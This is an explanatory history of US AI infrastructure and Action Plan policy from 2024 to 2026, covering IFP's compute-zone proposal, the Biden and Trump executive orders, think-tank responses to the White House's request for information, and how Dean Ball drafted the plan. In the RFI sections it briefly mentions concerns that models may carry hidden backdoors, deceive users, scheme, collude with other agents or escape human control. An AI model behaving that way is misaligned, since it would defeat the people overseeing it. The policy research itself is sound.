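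- Section 1706 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 allows loans to rebuild old energy sites, such as idle coal plants.
- Section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act allows the government to acquire land, though only for the act's own purposes, which are mainly nuclear.
- The Endangered Species Act exempts projects that the Secretary of Defense finds necessary for national security.

The main source of delay was the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions before approving them. Agencies can skip the long studies for types of work that rarely do significant harm, known as categorical exclusions, and a 2023 law lets one agency adopt another's exclusions. IFP wanted more exclusions, for example for design work and early purchases of materials.

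IFP also suggested that Title III, which lets the president act "without regard to the limitations of existing law", might allow agencies to waive parts of NEPA and even override local zoning. It admitted that this would break with practice, because agencies had until then done NEPA reviews for all such projects.

In return, companies would have to protect their models against the most capable attackers, such as Chinese state hackers. IFP did not expect them to do this unprompted, because a company that spends money and time on security instead of its next model may fall behind a rival that takes the risk. Much of the harm from theft would also fall on the public, since a thief can run a stolen model for far less than it cost to train. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security. If every company in the zones had to meet the same standards, and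 got power sooner for doing so, the careful ones would no longer be at a disadvantage.

The CHIPS and Science Act set a precedent by giving chipmakers money on conditions that included limits on expanding in China. But such a deal binds only the companies that want the government's help. A company that could find power and permits on its own could stay outside the zones and have weaker security, so the help has to be worth more than the added security costs.

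IFP listed several existing standards for companies to meet, including Level 3 of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors and the "High" level of FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services. IFP thought these were not enough for AI data centers, so it also wanted federal agencies to stage test attacks on the sites, screen staff and help track equipment shipments.

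### Biden's order of January 2025

Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), covers many of the same topics as IFP's proposal.

| Subject | IFP's proposal | Biden's order |
|---|---|---|
| Federal sites | Survey federal land and old energy sites | Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three sites, if possible, by 28 February 2025 |
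| Geothermal power | Use areas with high geothermal potential as zones | Interior Department to designate at least five "priority geothermal zones", if possible, and put permits there first |
| Other power | Mostly gas at first, with cleaner sources later | Enough new clean power to match each data center's use hour by hour |
| Permits | Defense Production Act, emergency powers and categorical exclusions | Dedicated staff, shared environmental studies and categorical exclusions, with a goal of issuing all construction permits by the end of 2025 |
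| Security | Existing federal standards, plus direct help from agencies | Lease terms on cyber, physical and supply-chain security, using standards that NIST and AISI would identify |

The departments were to invite bids by 31 March and announce winners by 30 June. Companies would aim to start building by 1 January 2026 and to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

In one respect, the order required more of companies than IFP had proposed. Anyone running a frontier data center on a federal site would have had to sign an agreement with AISI on evaluating the models developed there. Companies would also have had to report their investors, and the departments could require them to exclude certain investors on national security grounds. The Defense Department had a year to write regulations, with penalties, to protect the computing hardware on its sites, and the Energy Department was to impose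 much the same rules at its own sites.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) thought the order was a good start but had three gaps. First, it did too little to speed up permits or relieve the shortage of turbines. Second, it required clean power, which ruled out gas plants unless they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide, even though IFP expected gas to supply much of the power in the near term. Third, its security terms were too weak to stop a determined foreign government.

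The two were close on geothermal power. Fist and Datta estimated that one injection well and two production wells could together generate 10 megawatts, so a 5-gigawatt cluster would need 1,500 wells. The US oil and gas industry could easily drill that many in five years, since its recent rate of drilling would be enough for over 130 gigawatts. The estimate assumes that the rock yields as much heat as they expected, but a pilot plant by the company Fervo had produced only 3.5 megawatts.

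### IFP's part in the order

Biden signed the order before IFP published its full proposal, so the published paper cannot have been the order's source. His officials could still have read the October paper or talked to Fist and Datta.

Biden's officials could have gotten the idea elsewhere. The order refers to a White House task force on AI data centers and dates its announcement to 29 October 2024, so the government was already working on the problem. OpenAI, which needed the electricity, had its own plan for special economic districts, as reported in PYMNTS's *An OpenAI Push for ‘Digital Enterprise Zones’ May Supercharge US AI Development*. Biden's officials would also likely have favored clean energy without a think tank's advice.

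There is some evidence of contact between IFP and the people who wrote the order. ChinaTalk's *Energy* is a joint interview with Fist, Datta and Ben Della Rocca, who helped write the order and had been a director on Biden's National Security Council. But it took place after Della Rocca had left the government, and it doesn't show that he had worked with the other two before. An IFP employee later said that IFP had been "very happy" with some of the order's geothermal provisions, which is not the same as claiming credit for them. Datta had been writing about geothermal power for IFP since at least October 2023, so IFP probably had its best chance of influencing the order in those provisions. None of this shows that a particular clause came from IFP.

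### Trump's order of July 2025

IFP kept promoting the zones after Trump took office. In March 2025, the Institute for Progress (2025) reduced the proposal to five steps for the White House in its recommendations for the AI Action Plan. In May, the proposal appeared again as Rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, part of a book of proposals on technology and industry. The book's contributors included groups with better Republican connections than IFP. The Washington Examiner's *A Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook for the US* (2025) lists American Compass, a conservative think tank, and the Foundation for American Innovation among them.

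Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out. It revoked Biden's order but kept that order's two main forms of help, faster permits and federal land.

On permits, the order gave agencies ten days to list categorical exclusions that could help data centers, and told the White House's environmental council to work with them on new ones. It also presumed that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost would not trigger a NEPA review. IFP had complained that companies could not draw on federal loans until NEPA reviews were complete, and the presumption addressed that problem differently. Other clauses dealt with endangered species, water permits and the reuse of polluted industrial sites.

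The Interior and Energy Departments were to authorize data centers on sites they had identified, and the Defense Department could lease out parts of military bases. One of the laws cited for this, section 2201 of title 42 of the US Code, contains the Atomic Energy Act power that IFP had recommended using. The citation is weak evidence of IFP's influence, because this is one of the Energy Department's ordinary powers over property and its lawyers would probably have cited it anyway.

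The order covered many more projects than IFP had proposed. A data center could qualify with $500 million of investment or 100 megawatts of new demand, compared with the 5-gigawatt minimum for a Special Compute Zone. Trump also dropped the clean power requirement and offered help for gas equipment, as IFP had asked, and for coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment. IFP had also asked for a czar and for use of the Defense Production Act, but the order included neither.

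IFP had asked Trump to strengthen Biden's security terms, but he removed them almost six months before the Defense Department's regulations were due. His order has no cybersecurity standards for private data centers, no agreements on testing models and no screening of investors. It lists security as one of several ways a project can qualify for help, and it makes leases on military bases "subject to security and force protection considerations", which concerns the safety of the base. As a result, companies could get the help without the duties IFP had wanted in exchange.

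### The argument over federal land

Soon after leaving OSTP in August 2025, Dean Ball, the Action Plan's main author, defended this approach in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview by an IFP employee.

Ball did not think a lack of land was holding data centers back, and he expected the federal government to be a poor landlord. The government can set whatever lease terms it wants, so officials who start with cybersecurity requirements could later add unrelated ones. Using public land also had a political drawback, because some people saw it as a sacrifice for the benefit of "distant billionaires in California". Ball wanted agencies to keep the option of using federal land but to emphasize it much less than Biden had.

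Ball was "more okay" with IFP's version. He explained that Fist had wanted to use federal land as a way to attach conditions such as cybersecurity guarantees, which Ball called "a real thing". This is better evidence than anything from the Biden period that a White House official knew the proposal and understood its purpose. It doesn't show that the proposal succeeded, because the administration left the conditions out.

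IFP replied in an editor's note to the Statecraft interview. It agreed that there was plenty of private land, but argued that federal land has the advantage of a single authority that handles approval, permits and siting, and can use national security powers to speed up construction. It added that the government owns huge unused areas, often of little ecological value.

This answers the point about scarcity but not the one about leases. Biden's order is a good example of what worried Ball. Besides security, its lease terms covered clean power, American-made chips and computing time for startups. Bidders' labor standards also counted in choosing winners. IFP itself objected to the clean power rule. A signed lease does give a company some protection, so a later administration could more easily impose new terms on new tenants than on existing ones.

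IFP claims that building on federal land is faster, but it acknowledges in its own paper that energy projects there automatically trigger a NEPA review, while a private project without federal money or permits may avoid one. Federal land therefore saves time only if agencies use their exclusions and special powers.

### What had happened by August 2026

The Energy Department named 16 possible sites in April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force. After the Action Plan came out, the department chose four of them for a first round, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of federal progress up to 27 August 2026.

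In September 2025 the department asked for proposals to build on the land of the Idaho National Laboratory, and each proposal had to include a security plan. That brought back a little of what IFP had wanted, although asking bidders for a plan is much weaker than holding them to a fixed standard. NIST later published a draft guide to security gaps in AI data centers, a subject IFP had urged it to study. The draft offers basic recommendations and does not bind private companies. (The government's own high-security data centers are a separate project.)

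The National Nuclear Security Administration picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease in phases for a data center with its own power supply at Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina. By late August 2026, Amentum did not have a final lease, and the project still needed permits and safety and security reviews.

Trump's order also encouraged data centers to use FAST-41, a process created by a 2015 transport law. A federal council coordinates agencies' reviews of a project and publishes a schedule for them. An expansion of QTS's data center in Richmond was the first data center project to enter the process, followed by the PORTS Technology Campus in Ohio. The Wilson Center sees these projects as signs that agencies are using the process, but found no evidence yet that permits were arriving faster.

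Help with land and permits had produced administrative output but no working result. The audit found no completed data centers or new power supplies attributable to the plan, and explained this by how hard it has become to build infrastructure in the United States. Thirteen months is a short time for construction, since by IFP's estimate even a gas plant takes at least three years. The leases are a fairer test of the government's own speed. Biden had wanted construction to start by 1 January 2026, and almost eight months later Amentum was still negotiating.

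## February and March 2025: the White House asks for ideas

In March 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) sent the White House a 14-page response to its public request for ideas. About two pages covered IFP's data center proposal. Some ten thousand other people and organisations also responded.

The request followed from Executive Order 14179, which Donald Trump signed on 23 January 2025. The order set the goal of AI dominance and put three officials in charge of producing an AI Action Plan: the president's assistant for science and technology, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and the National Security Advisor.

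### What the notice asked

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) appeared on 6 February. The foundation hosts the coordinating office of NITRD, a federal program for computing research, and that office collected the answers for OSTP. OSTP asked which policy actions deserved the highest priority and encouraged people to propose concrete ones. It suggested about twenty topics, including chips, energy, open source development, cybersecurity, risks, safety standards and export controls, but not discrimination or civil rights.

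The notice also described Joe Biden's AI order, which Trump had just revoked, as a set of burdensome requirements that had held back private innovation. Respondents could therefore expect proposals to restore any part of it to be unwelcome.

People had until 15 March, a little over five weeks, to send up to 15 pages. This favored groups that already had proposals. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a bipartisan defense think tank, had published *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025) on inauguration day, and its staff drew on the same analysis for their response.

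Each response had to state that the government could reuse its contents "without attribution", so the lack of credit for a group in the Action Plan is not evidence that officials ignored that group.

The responses went online on 24 April on NITRD's page *Comments Received in Response to* (2025). The office also planned to consider them when it updated a separate national plan for AI research, so ideas left out of the Action Plan could still be included in that one. The total of 10,068 excludes duplicates and irrelevant messages, which NITRD removed.

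### Ten thousand answers

The Institute for Progress (IFP) used AI to extract 4,784 separate recommendations from the answers to the White House's request. It then clustered similar recommendations into 20 topics and tagged each recommendation with one or more topics. IFP published the results as a searchable database five days after the answers came out.

Individuals had sent 9,313 of the submissions, or about 93%. Some 95% of those concerned AI and copyright, often its effect on artists, and over 90% were very short and negative, without much policy content. About 40% of the individuals gave no name or an obvious pseudonym. IFP found 721 submissions from organisations, which it thought most likely to contain substantive ideas. (These two groups add up to 10,034, and IFP does not explain the other 34.)

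Nearly nine thousand people who answered the request for information wrote about copyright, mostly in anger. In *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025), Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) urged the government to "zealously defend" the use of copyrighted data to train AI. Because a request for information is not a vote, officials were free to give his answer more weight than all the others.

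IFP gave counts for eight topics close to its own interests:

| Topic | Recommendations | A typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | Faster permits for energy projects |
| Security | 721 | Standards for protecting AI labs from theft |
| Talent and education | 662 | Immigration reform for AI experts |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | Standard tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Government procurement | 476 | Quicker approval of AI services |
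| Basic science | 462 | More federal research funding |
| Export controls | 194 | A bigger budget for BIS |
| Open source | 156 | Funding for open models |

Think tanks wrote more than other organisations about security and export controls. The companies developing frontier models preferred infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and tended to avoid discussing evidence of risks. Organisations most often chose the Commerce Department, which housed both the AI Safety Institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security, to carry out their recommendations, assigning it about 12% of them.

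The counts are a rough guide to what people wrote about and are less reliable as a guide to what they wanted. IFP reported no error rate for the AI's reading. A long submission also counts many times. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) numbered 26 recommendations in its answer, while the 721 organisations could not have averaged more than about seven.

The clusters can also hide disagreements. One theme under evidence of risks combines proposals for "requiring/allowing" labs to disclose security breaches and malfunctions, although whether to require or only allow disclosure was one of the main disputes among the groups. Most of the export control recommendations called for stronger or more effective controls, but many others called for lighter ones, and all are counted in the 194. Finally, IFP, which did the counting, had submitted competing recommendations of its own.

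### The Institute for Progress's submission

The Institute for Progress proposed four large, publicly funded research projects to make AI more reliable and secure. It argued that companies were already spending enormous sums on making AI more capable but giving much less attention to reliability and security.

The most ambitious proposal was in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. Developers can measure what a model does without knowing why, so they have no reliable way to find a backdoor, a hidden change that makes the model misbehave when a certain trigger appears. IFP wanted an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project to map how models process information. Defense agencies could coordinate it, since the military needs to trust its own models and understand those of its rivals. They would offer prizes for new techniques or promise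 to buy a method that met set criteria, so the government would pay only for success.

IFP's second project was hardware security. The newest Nvidia systems could keep a model encrypted while it ran on a single rack of servers, but not robustly enough to protect a whole cluster. An attacker with physical access might also open a chip, or work out its secrets from the electromagnetic signals it gives off. IFP proposed a prize for tamper-resistant enclosures that would not slow the chips down much.

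Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. It can rule out whole classes of security flaws, but it had taken too much work for most software. Verifying one small operating system kernel, seL4, took five years. IFP thought AI could do much of the work, and it proposed a joint program by the Defense Department, DARPA and the National Science Foundation. The program would assemble examples of old code matched with specifications and proofs, train AI systems on them, and then try the results on critical infrastructure that is too expensive to rebuild.

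The last project was a pilot data center that IFP wanted the Defense Department to build and run, partly to develop AI for national security and partly to work out the best ways to protect models. It would meet Security Level 4, meaning it could withstand routine attacks by the most capable state hackers. RAND, a research organisation that works extensively for the Pentagon, had defined this level as part of a series for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to IFP, no AI training center in the world had reached Level 4.

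IFP also wanted to keep AISI but narrow its job. AISI had a good technical team and the trust of industry, and it could hire quickly because it was part of NIST. But NIST's mission is not national security, and IFP feared that AISI would drift into writing general guidelines unless the White House asked for something else. It suggested that the Commerce Secretary or the National Security Council give AISI three tasks: assess what American and foreign models can do, report regularly to national security officials on the implications, and advise on technical details such as thresholds in export rules.

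The administration was less likely to accept its immigration proposals, since Trump had campaigned on restricting immigration. IFP pointed out that immigrants had founded 66% of the top AI startups, and that 72% of those founders had first come on student visas. It asked for about a dozen changes, including adding AI fields to the government's list of shortage occupations, letting the spouses of O-1 visa holders work, and issuing green cards left unused in earlier years. It also wanted a recruitment program modeled on Project Paperclip, which brought German scientists to the United States after the Second World War.

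### Sixty shell companies

IFP's most detailed proposals concerned AI chips. Under the rules of early 2025, a company in most countries could import up to 1,700 advanced chips a year, counted in units of Nvidia's H100, without a license. The limit applied to each company and not to the country, so a smuggler could get around it by setting up more companies. IFP's example used 60 shell companies:

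60 × 1,700 = 102,000 chips

That was as many as the largest data centers then under construction would hold, and each order would have looked small and legal.

IFP preferred what it called conditional export controls to banning more exports, which would reduce American chipmakers' sales and encourage foreign buyers to look for other suppliers. When BIS found a smuggling problem, it would tighten the limit but exempt chips with features that make smuggling harder. In the suspected smuggling hubs, BIS would cut the number of ordinary chips a company could import, and allow the rest of the 1,700 only if they had a feature such as location tracking.

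IFP did not say how low the new limit should be. If it were 100, the 60 shell companies could get only 6,000 untracked chips in total, and the smuggler would need 1,020 companies to get back to 102,000. An honest buyer could still have 1,700. The chipmaker would also have a commercial reason to develop the tracking feature, since it could then sell more chips. The plan depends on a feature that smugglers cannot switch off, and IFP acknowledged that some of the more advanced features still needed research.

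Its other proposal was to control chips by how fast they read their memory. The existing rules restricted chips that were good at training models, so Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, with less computing power but very fast memory. Memory speed matters a great deal when a model is answering questions, because the chip has to read most or all of the model's weights to produce each small piece of text. The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second and the H100 reads 3.35, which fits IFP's statement that the H20 was 20% faster at this work, even though it was the weaker chip for training.

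By 2025 the newest models reasoned at length before answering, and developers were training new models on the output of existing ones. Both practices made the H20, whose memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, more valuable. IFP proposed restricting any data center chip whose memory delivers more than 2 terabytes a second. It set the limit well below the H20's speed but above the 1.6 terabytes of the best Chinese chip, because a lower limit would have stopped American companies from selling chips that China could already make. The drawback is that someone has to revise a fixed limit when Chinese chips improve.

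BIS would have to enforce all this. IFP wanted Congress to grant the bureau's request for an extra $32 million, which IFP put at a quarter of the price of one F-35 fighter. Hammond asked for about $25 million a year for five years to modernize the bureau's technology, and noted that BIS had two Mandarin speakers on staff and two inspection officers for all of China.

### What the other groups wanted

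AISI's survival was uncertain in March 2025, and most of the safety-minded groups asked for it to continue in some form. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) made this its first recommendation, and wanted AISI to keep the White House informed about new dangers and to test foreign models such as DeepSeek's R1. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed an "AI Center of Excellence" at NIST with much the same functions, and left the government to decide whether to restructure, move or replace AISI.

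ARI looked for ways to act without new laws. The government buys a lot of AI, so it could refuse to contract with any lab that had not shown that its best models had strong safeguards against helping anyone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. The intelligence agencies would also offer to run realistic test attacks on the labs. These tests would be mandatory only for labs that wanted defense contracts or a data center on federal land. This approach is quick, but a company that can do without the government's business could ignore it.

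ARI also wanted to keep and strengthen the federal framework for synthesis screening, which means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of dangerous use. If a model's safeguards failed and a terrorist obtained the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, they would still need someone to make it. ARI suggested sorting customers by risk, as banks do, so that a known university laboratory would face fewer checks than a stranger with an unusual order. The CNAS response, *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025), also recommended better screening, including at cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. Much of the rest of ARI's document covered topics unrelated to catastrophe, including drug discovery, substitutes for rare earths, vocational training and scams against the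 elderly.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) gave more technical detail than the others. It asked NIST for security standards matching RAND's Levels 4 and 5, and wanted AI developers, chipmakers and cloud providers to count as critical infrastructure, which would bring them more federal help. It proposed classified tests of cyber capabilities by the National Security Agency and of nuclear capabilities by the National Nuclear Security Administration. It also wanted NIST's own test standards to cover whether models deceive their users, scheme, collude with other AI agents or automate AI research. These are the main worries of people who think humans could lose control of AI, but IAPS presented them as further capabilities relevant to national security that NIST should learn to measure.

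The proposals from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) were closer to the mainstream. They included incident reporting, whistleblower protections, research on how to test advanced models, more competition in the AI industry, and a task force to monitor technology transfers to China.

In FAI's response, Hammond supported voluntary standards, wanted the Department of Government Efficiency to drive the government's adoption of AI, and asked for Special Compute Zones in place of Biden's data center order. More surprisingly, given FAI's reputation, he also asked Trump to reinstate a modified version of the clause in Biden's AI order that required developers to report on their most powerful models. His version would apply to models that clearly advanced the state of the art on tests of dangerous capabilities, instead of models trained with more than a certain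 amount of computing. He proposed that a round-the-clock operations center, coordinated by a senior official on the National Security Council staff, follow developments at the labs. The center could use the Defense Production Act to compel the labs to provide information.

Hammond's reason was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human experts in any field, might be close. He cited forecasts that a weak form could arrive as early as 2026. He argued that open models and cheaper computing would later let others do what the leading labs could already do, so the government needed to watch the labs to know what was coming.

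### Requests for a halt or a license

Jason Van Beek wrote the Future of Life Institute's response after 20 years as an adviser to John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate. In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, Van Beek (2025) asked for a moratorium on AI systems that might escape human control, including any that can improve or copy themselves. He wanted all advanced systems to have an off-switch that triggers automatically when they behave dangerously and that only a human can reset. He also asked for a ban on models that are better than humans at persuasion, and a requirement to report critical security incidents within 72 hours.

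He wrote these proposals with the president in mind. The moratorium appears under a heading about protecting the presidency from "an out-of-control AI or rival authority". A whistleblower program would also expose "engineered social agendas", a phrase that echoes the president's order. The White House Faith Office would help lead a council of religious representatives to advise on AI.

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, made fewer concessions to its audience. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) compares AGI to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* and warns that "we will all be dead" if companies rush ahead. It wanted Congress to turn AISI into an independent regulator, with commissioners from both parties and fees from the companies it oversaw. The regulator would issue three kinds of license:

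- A developer would need a training license for any model above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2024 early warning memo.
- A data center would need a compute license if it could perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which takes roughly 100 H100 chips.
- A company building a product on a licensed model would need an application license that stated the product's purpose.

A data center just at the compute threshold would need about three years to train a model that takes 10^25 operations. ControlAI's rules would therefore have covered many sites far too small to train a frontier model on their own. The rules would also have banned some AI systems of any size, including those that improve other AI systems and those that surpass humans at general tasks. ControlAI then wanted Trump to negotiate an international agreement on the same terms, and it called that agreement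 the biggest deal in human history.

### Where they agreed and where they parted

| Group | Testing and disclosure | Main danger named | Open-weight models | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | Government testing, with no duty on companies to take part | National security | Promote, except those with dangerous cyber or biological abilities | Not addressed |
| FAI | Voluntary standards, compulsory disclosure | China, and the arrival of AGI | Promote American ones, test foreign ones | Not addressed |
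| ARI | Safeguards compulsory for federal contractors, incident reports voluntary | National security | Test foreign ones | Not addressed, though it opposed a moratorium without federal safeguards |
| IAPS | Voluntary | National security | No restrictions proposed | Not addressed |
| CNAS | More government capacity to assess risk | National security | Keep assessing the risk | Not among its main requests |
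| CSET | Research on testing, incident reports | China, and harm from AI systems | Promote | Not among its main requests |
| Future of Life Institute | Compulsory off-switches and incident reports | Loss of control | Export controls on the most dangerous, with no open-source exception | Not addressed |
| ControlAI | License before training | Loss of control and extinction | No exemption proposed | Not addressed |

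Open-weight models are those that anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall them or stop someone from removing their safeguards, so Van Beek wanted export controls on the most dangerous ones. The case for open models is that they are cheaper to use, easier to study and available for anyone to build on. Stanford HAI (2025), the university's institute for human-centered AI, put open innovation first among its four priorities. IFP added that governments and utilities would be running somebody's open models anyway, so it was better for the United States if those models were American. The month before, people had downloaded Meta's open models about 30 million times and DeepSeek's about 15 million times.

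The column on state laws is nearly empty because the federal fight over them became serious only later in the year. The position of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) comes from its July statement, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*.

There was much more agreement on chips. IFP, FAI and IAPS all wanted to restrict the H20 and reward people who reported smugglers. FAI and IAPS also asked for a central BIS register of chips and a study of "delay-based location verification," in which a server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A reply from a chip moved from Malaysia to Beijing could not reach a server in Singapore that quickly, and delaying the reply would only make the chip look farther away. The method fails if someone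 copies the chip's secret key onto another machine.

Some of the groups' proposals drew on work by the same people. IAPS supported its request with its own paper and a 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. Fist later wrote IFP's proposal for Special Compute Zones, and Withers contributed to the CNAS answer to OSTP. ARI cited a paper on chip smuggling that Fist had also co-written and, for its incident-reporting request, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists.

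The groups disagreed about how much power a chip should give the government. Van Beek wanted the chips behind the most dangerous models to shut down unless an authorized server regularly renewed their license. IFP warned that "kill switches" would undermine trust in American technology, and Hammond did not want location checks on chips sold to American users.

### How much to ask for

ARI called its recommendations "pragmatic, actionable" and said the executive branch could begin on them within the year. There is a good case for this approach, because OSTP had asked for concrete actions and its notice criticized an order whose main demand on AI developers was to report their test results. Officials who thought that requirement went too far were unlikely to agree to licensing, and a group that asked for licensing might find that nobody read its other ideas. ARI did not consider its list timid,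 and its director, Eric Gastfriend, warned in *ARI Urges Administration to Pursue Proactive AI Agenda* (MacKenzie) that a hands-off approach would repeat the mistakes of social media policy.

Modest measures can also prepare the government for stronger ones. Staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued that the government should develop tests and standards before it needed them, so that it could respond quickly if the technology changed. To require testing, for example, the government needs tests that work and people who can run them. In November, CNAS (2025) went further and set out how the government could prepare for mandatory testing in case voluntary testing proved inadequate.

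ControlAI had a reason not to wait, because it thought AGI might be only two to four years away and that once companies handed AI research over to AI systems, no country or company would control what happened next. If that is right, an office that can detect the danger but cannot stop anyone is of limited use. Candor also matters, because officials who read only about smuggled chips and bioweapons may not realize that some of the people writing to the White House fear human extinction, and they cannot take that risk seriously if nobody mentions it.

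Other groups tried to combine the two approaches. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on the danger of superintelligence, stated in its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that AI threatens human existence, but offered recommendations it thought worthwhile even for readers who didn't share its view on extinction. The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) began by agreeing with the White House that the right policies could secure a brighter future, then said the country was not on course for one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, wrote about leading a race and protecting American leadership in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*.

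Van Beek could adapt his language to present a moratorium as protection for the presidency, but a moratorium would still stop American companies from building what the president wanted them to build first. The wording might get a skeptical official to read on, though it could also strike them as flattery.

Hammond's request for compulsory disclosure suggests that some of the more cautious groups may have asked for too little. His organisation, FAI, had the best Republican connections, and it was willing to ask Trump to bring back part of Biden's order. But the request was less risky for Hammond because he made it alongside proposals for deregulation, and nobody was likely to see FAI as a holdover from the Biden administration. The same request from a group with Democratic leaders, such as ARI, might have been less welcome.

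Each group could send its own answer, so they did not have to agree on one approach. An official alarmed by ControlAI's proposed regulator might have found ARI's contract terms reasonable by comparison. But officials might also lump the groups together. David Sacks, one of the three advisers in charge of the plan, did so that November when he attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex". ControlAI's proposal also fit the request poorly, because only Congress could create its regulator and OSTP was collecting ideas for a plan addressed to federal agencies.

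## April to July 2025: how the Action Plan was drafted

Dean Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in April 2025, a few weeks after the deadline for public comments, and wrote most of the AI Action Plan. He left in August, then described in detail how the plan was drafted in several interviews and an essay, though only from his own point of view.

### How Ball got the job

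Ball had spent about ten years at think tanks, working mainly on state and local policy, before he started an AI newsletter in January 2024. He became known as a critic of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of large AI models to test them for safety. He was also a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, and wrote one of the Day One memos.

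A week or two after the 2024 election, Ball published an essay on what the new administration should do about AI. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he said he would have proposed much the same if Kamala Harris had won. People about to join the administration contacted him, and he eventually spoke to Michael Kratsios, Trump's choice to run OSTP, who asked if he would like to work there. The paperwork took several months. Congress gives OSTP a very small budget, so many of its staff formally belong to other agencies, universities or nonprofits.

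The essay served much the same purpose as a memo written for an incoming administration, except that the administration hired its author before adopting any of its proposals.

Ball had also been a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), the safety-minded group with the best Republican connections, before he went into government, and he returned as a senior fellow afterward. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that criticizes Ball's links to industry, notes that Kratsios once sat on FAI's board and that the former director of FAI's AI policy team now advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FAI therefore had ways to reach the government besides the response it sent in March.

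In July 2026 Ball became head of strategic futures at OpenAI, on a new team that works on the company's position on frontier AI policy. The watchdog points out that OpenAI lobbies for federal law to override state AI laws, a position Ball also supports. The job probably didn't influence his main interviews about the plan much, since he gave them almost a year before taking it.

### Holding the pen

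In Washington, whoever "holds the pen" keeps the master copy of a document and decides which changes to make. Some agency comments improve the text, but others contradict what another agency wants, and the person with the pen has to choose between them.

Trump had put three officials in charge of the plan, but OSTP led the writing, and Ball told Statecraft that he did the drafting himself for most of the process. OSTP had little other power, since it controlled no money that agencies needed and could not give them orders. It had 25 or 30 staff when Ball left, compared with about 150 under Biden, according to former staff he had spoken to. Ball merged everyone's changes from separate Word files because White House staff could not use Google Docs, a restriction he attributed to a law on preserving presidential records.

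Dean Ball wrote the first draft in roughly his first two weeks in the job, according to an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and thought it was not very different from the published plan. He told Statecraft that by late April, some six weeks after comments closed, the draft was about 75% similar to the final text. OSTP released the comments on 24 April, so most of the draft probably existed by the time outsiders could read each other's proposals.

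The 75% figure is Ball's impression, and he did not say how he arrived at it. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the figure was between two-thirds and 75%, and compared the April draft to a blurry picture that the agencies brought into focus. The comparison suggests he had settled most of the topics but not exactly what each agency would do. After April, an outside group probably had a better chance of changing the details of a recommendation than of adding a new subject.

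Ball's influence grew in late May, when Marco Rubio reorganized the National Security Council. Much of the council's technology work moved to OSTP, and anything related to AI went to Ball by default.

### Why agencies saw only their own passages

A White House document usually needs "clearance", the agreement of the agencies it affects. The White House normally calls together every agency with a stake in the subject to comment on the draft, but Ball split the plan up instead.

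The plan has three parts, each with about a dozen objectives. Each objective has a paragraph of explanation and a list of recommended actions. Ball sent each department the full text of any objective that gave it a task, so that it could see how the task fitted in. If the Energy Department appeared in only one of an objective's five actions, for example, it would get all five and the explanation. It would not get objectives that had nothing to do with energy. The Commerce Department appeared so often that it saw almost the whole plan.

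Ball estimated that he had 20 to 40 of these negotiations going at once. White House offices received the full text about a month before publication. Other agencies got it at the last minute, and Ball asked them to clear only their own passages.

He did not want career officials he had never met commenting on every part of the strategy, because he thought they would slow it down and might block some of the more interesting ideas. More readers would also have made a leak more likely, and officials sometimes leak a proposal on purpose, hoping that a bad newspaper story will turn senior people against it. Publishing a draft for comment would have been riskier still, because companies, members of Congress and foreign trade negotiators might have treated a tentative idea as government policy.

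Ball could take this shortcut because the plan only recommended actions. The executive orders Trump signed the same day were binding, so Ball put them through the usual process.

The drawback was that fewer people could catch mistakes. If Ball did not think to include an agency, it could not tell him, at least until the final days, that it already ran a similar program. He tried to anticipate objections by having an AI system play a skeptical agency lawyer. He described each idea to it in general terms, because drafts could not leave government computers. According to Ball, he did not use AI to write or edit any of the text, or show any of it to an AI system before publication.

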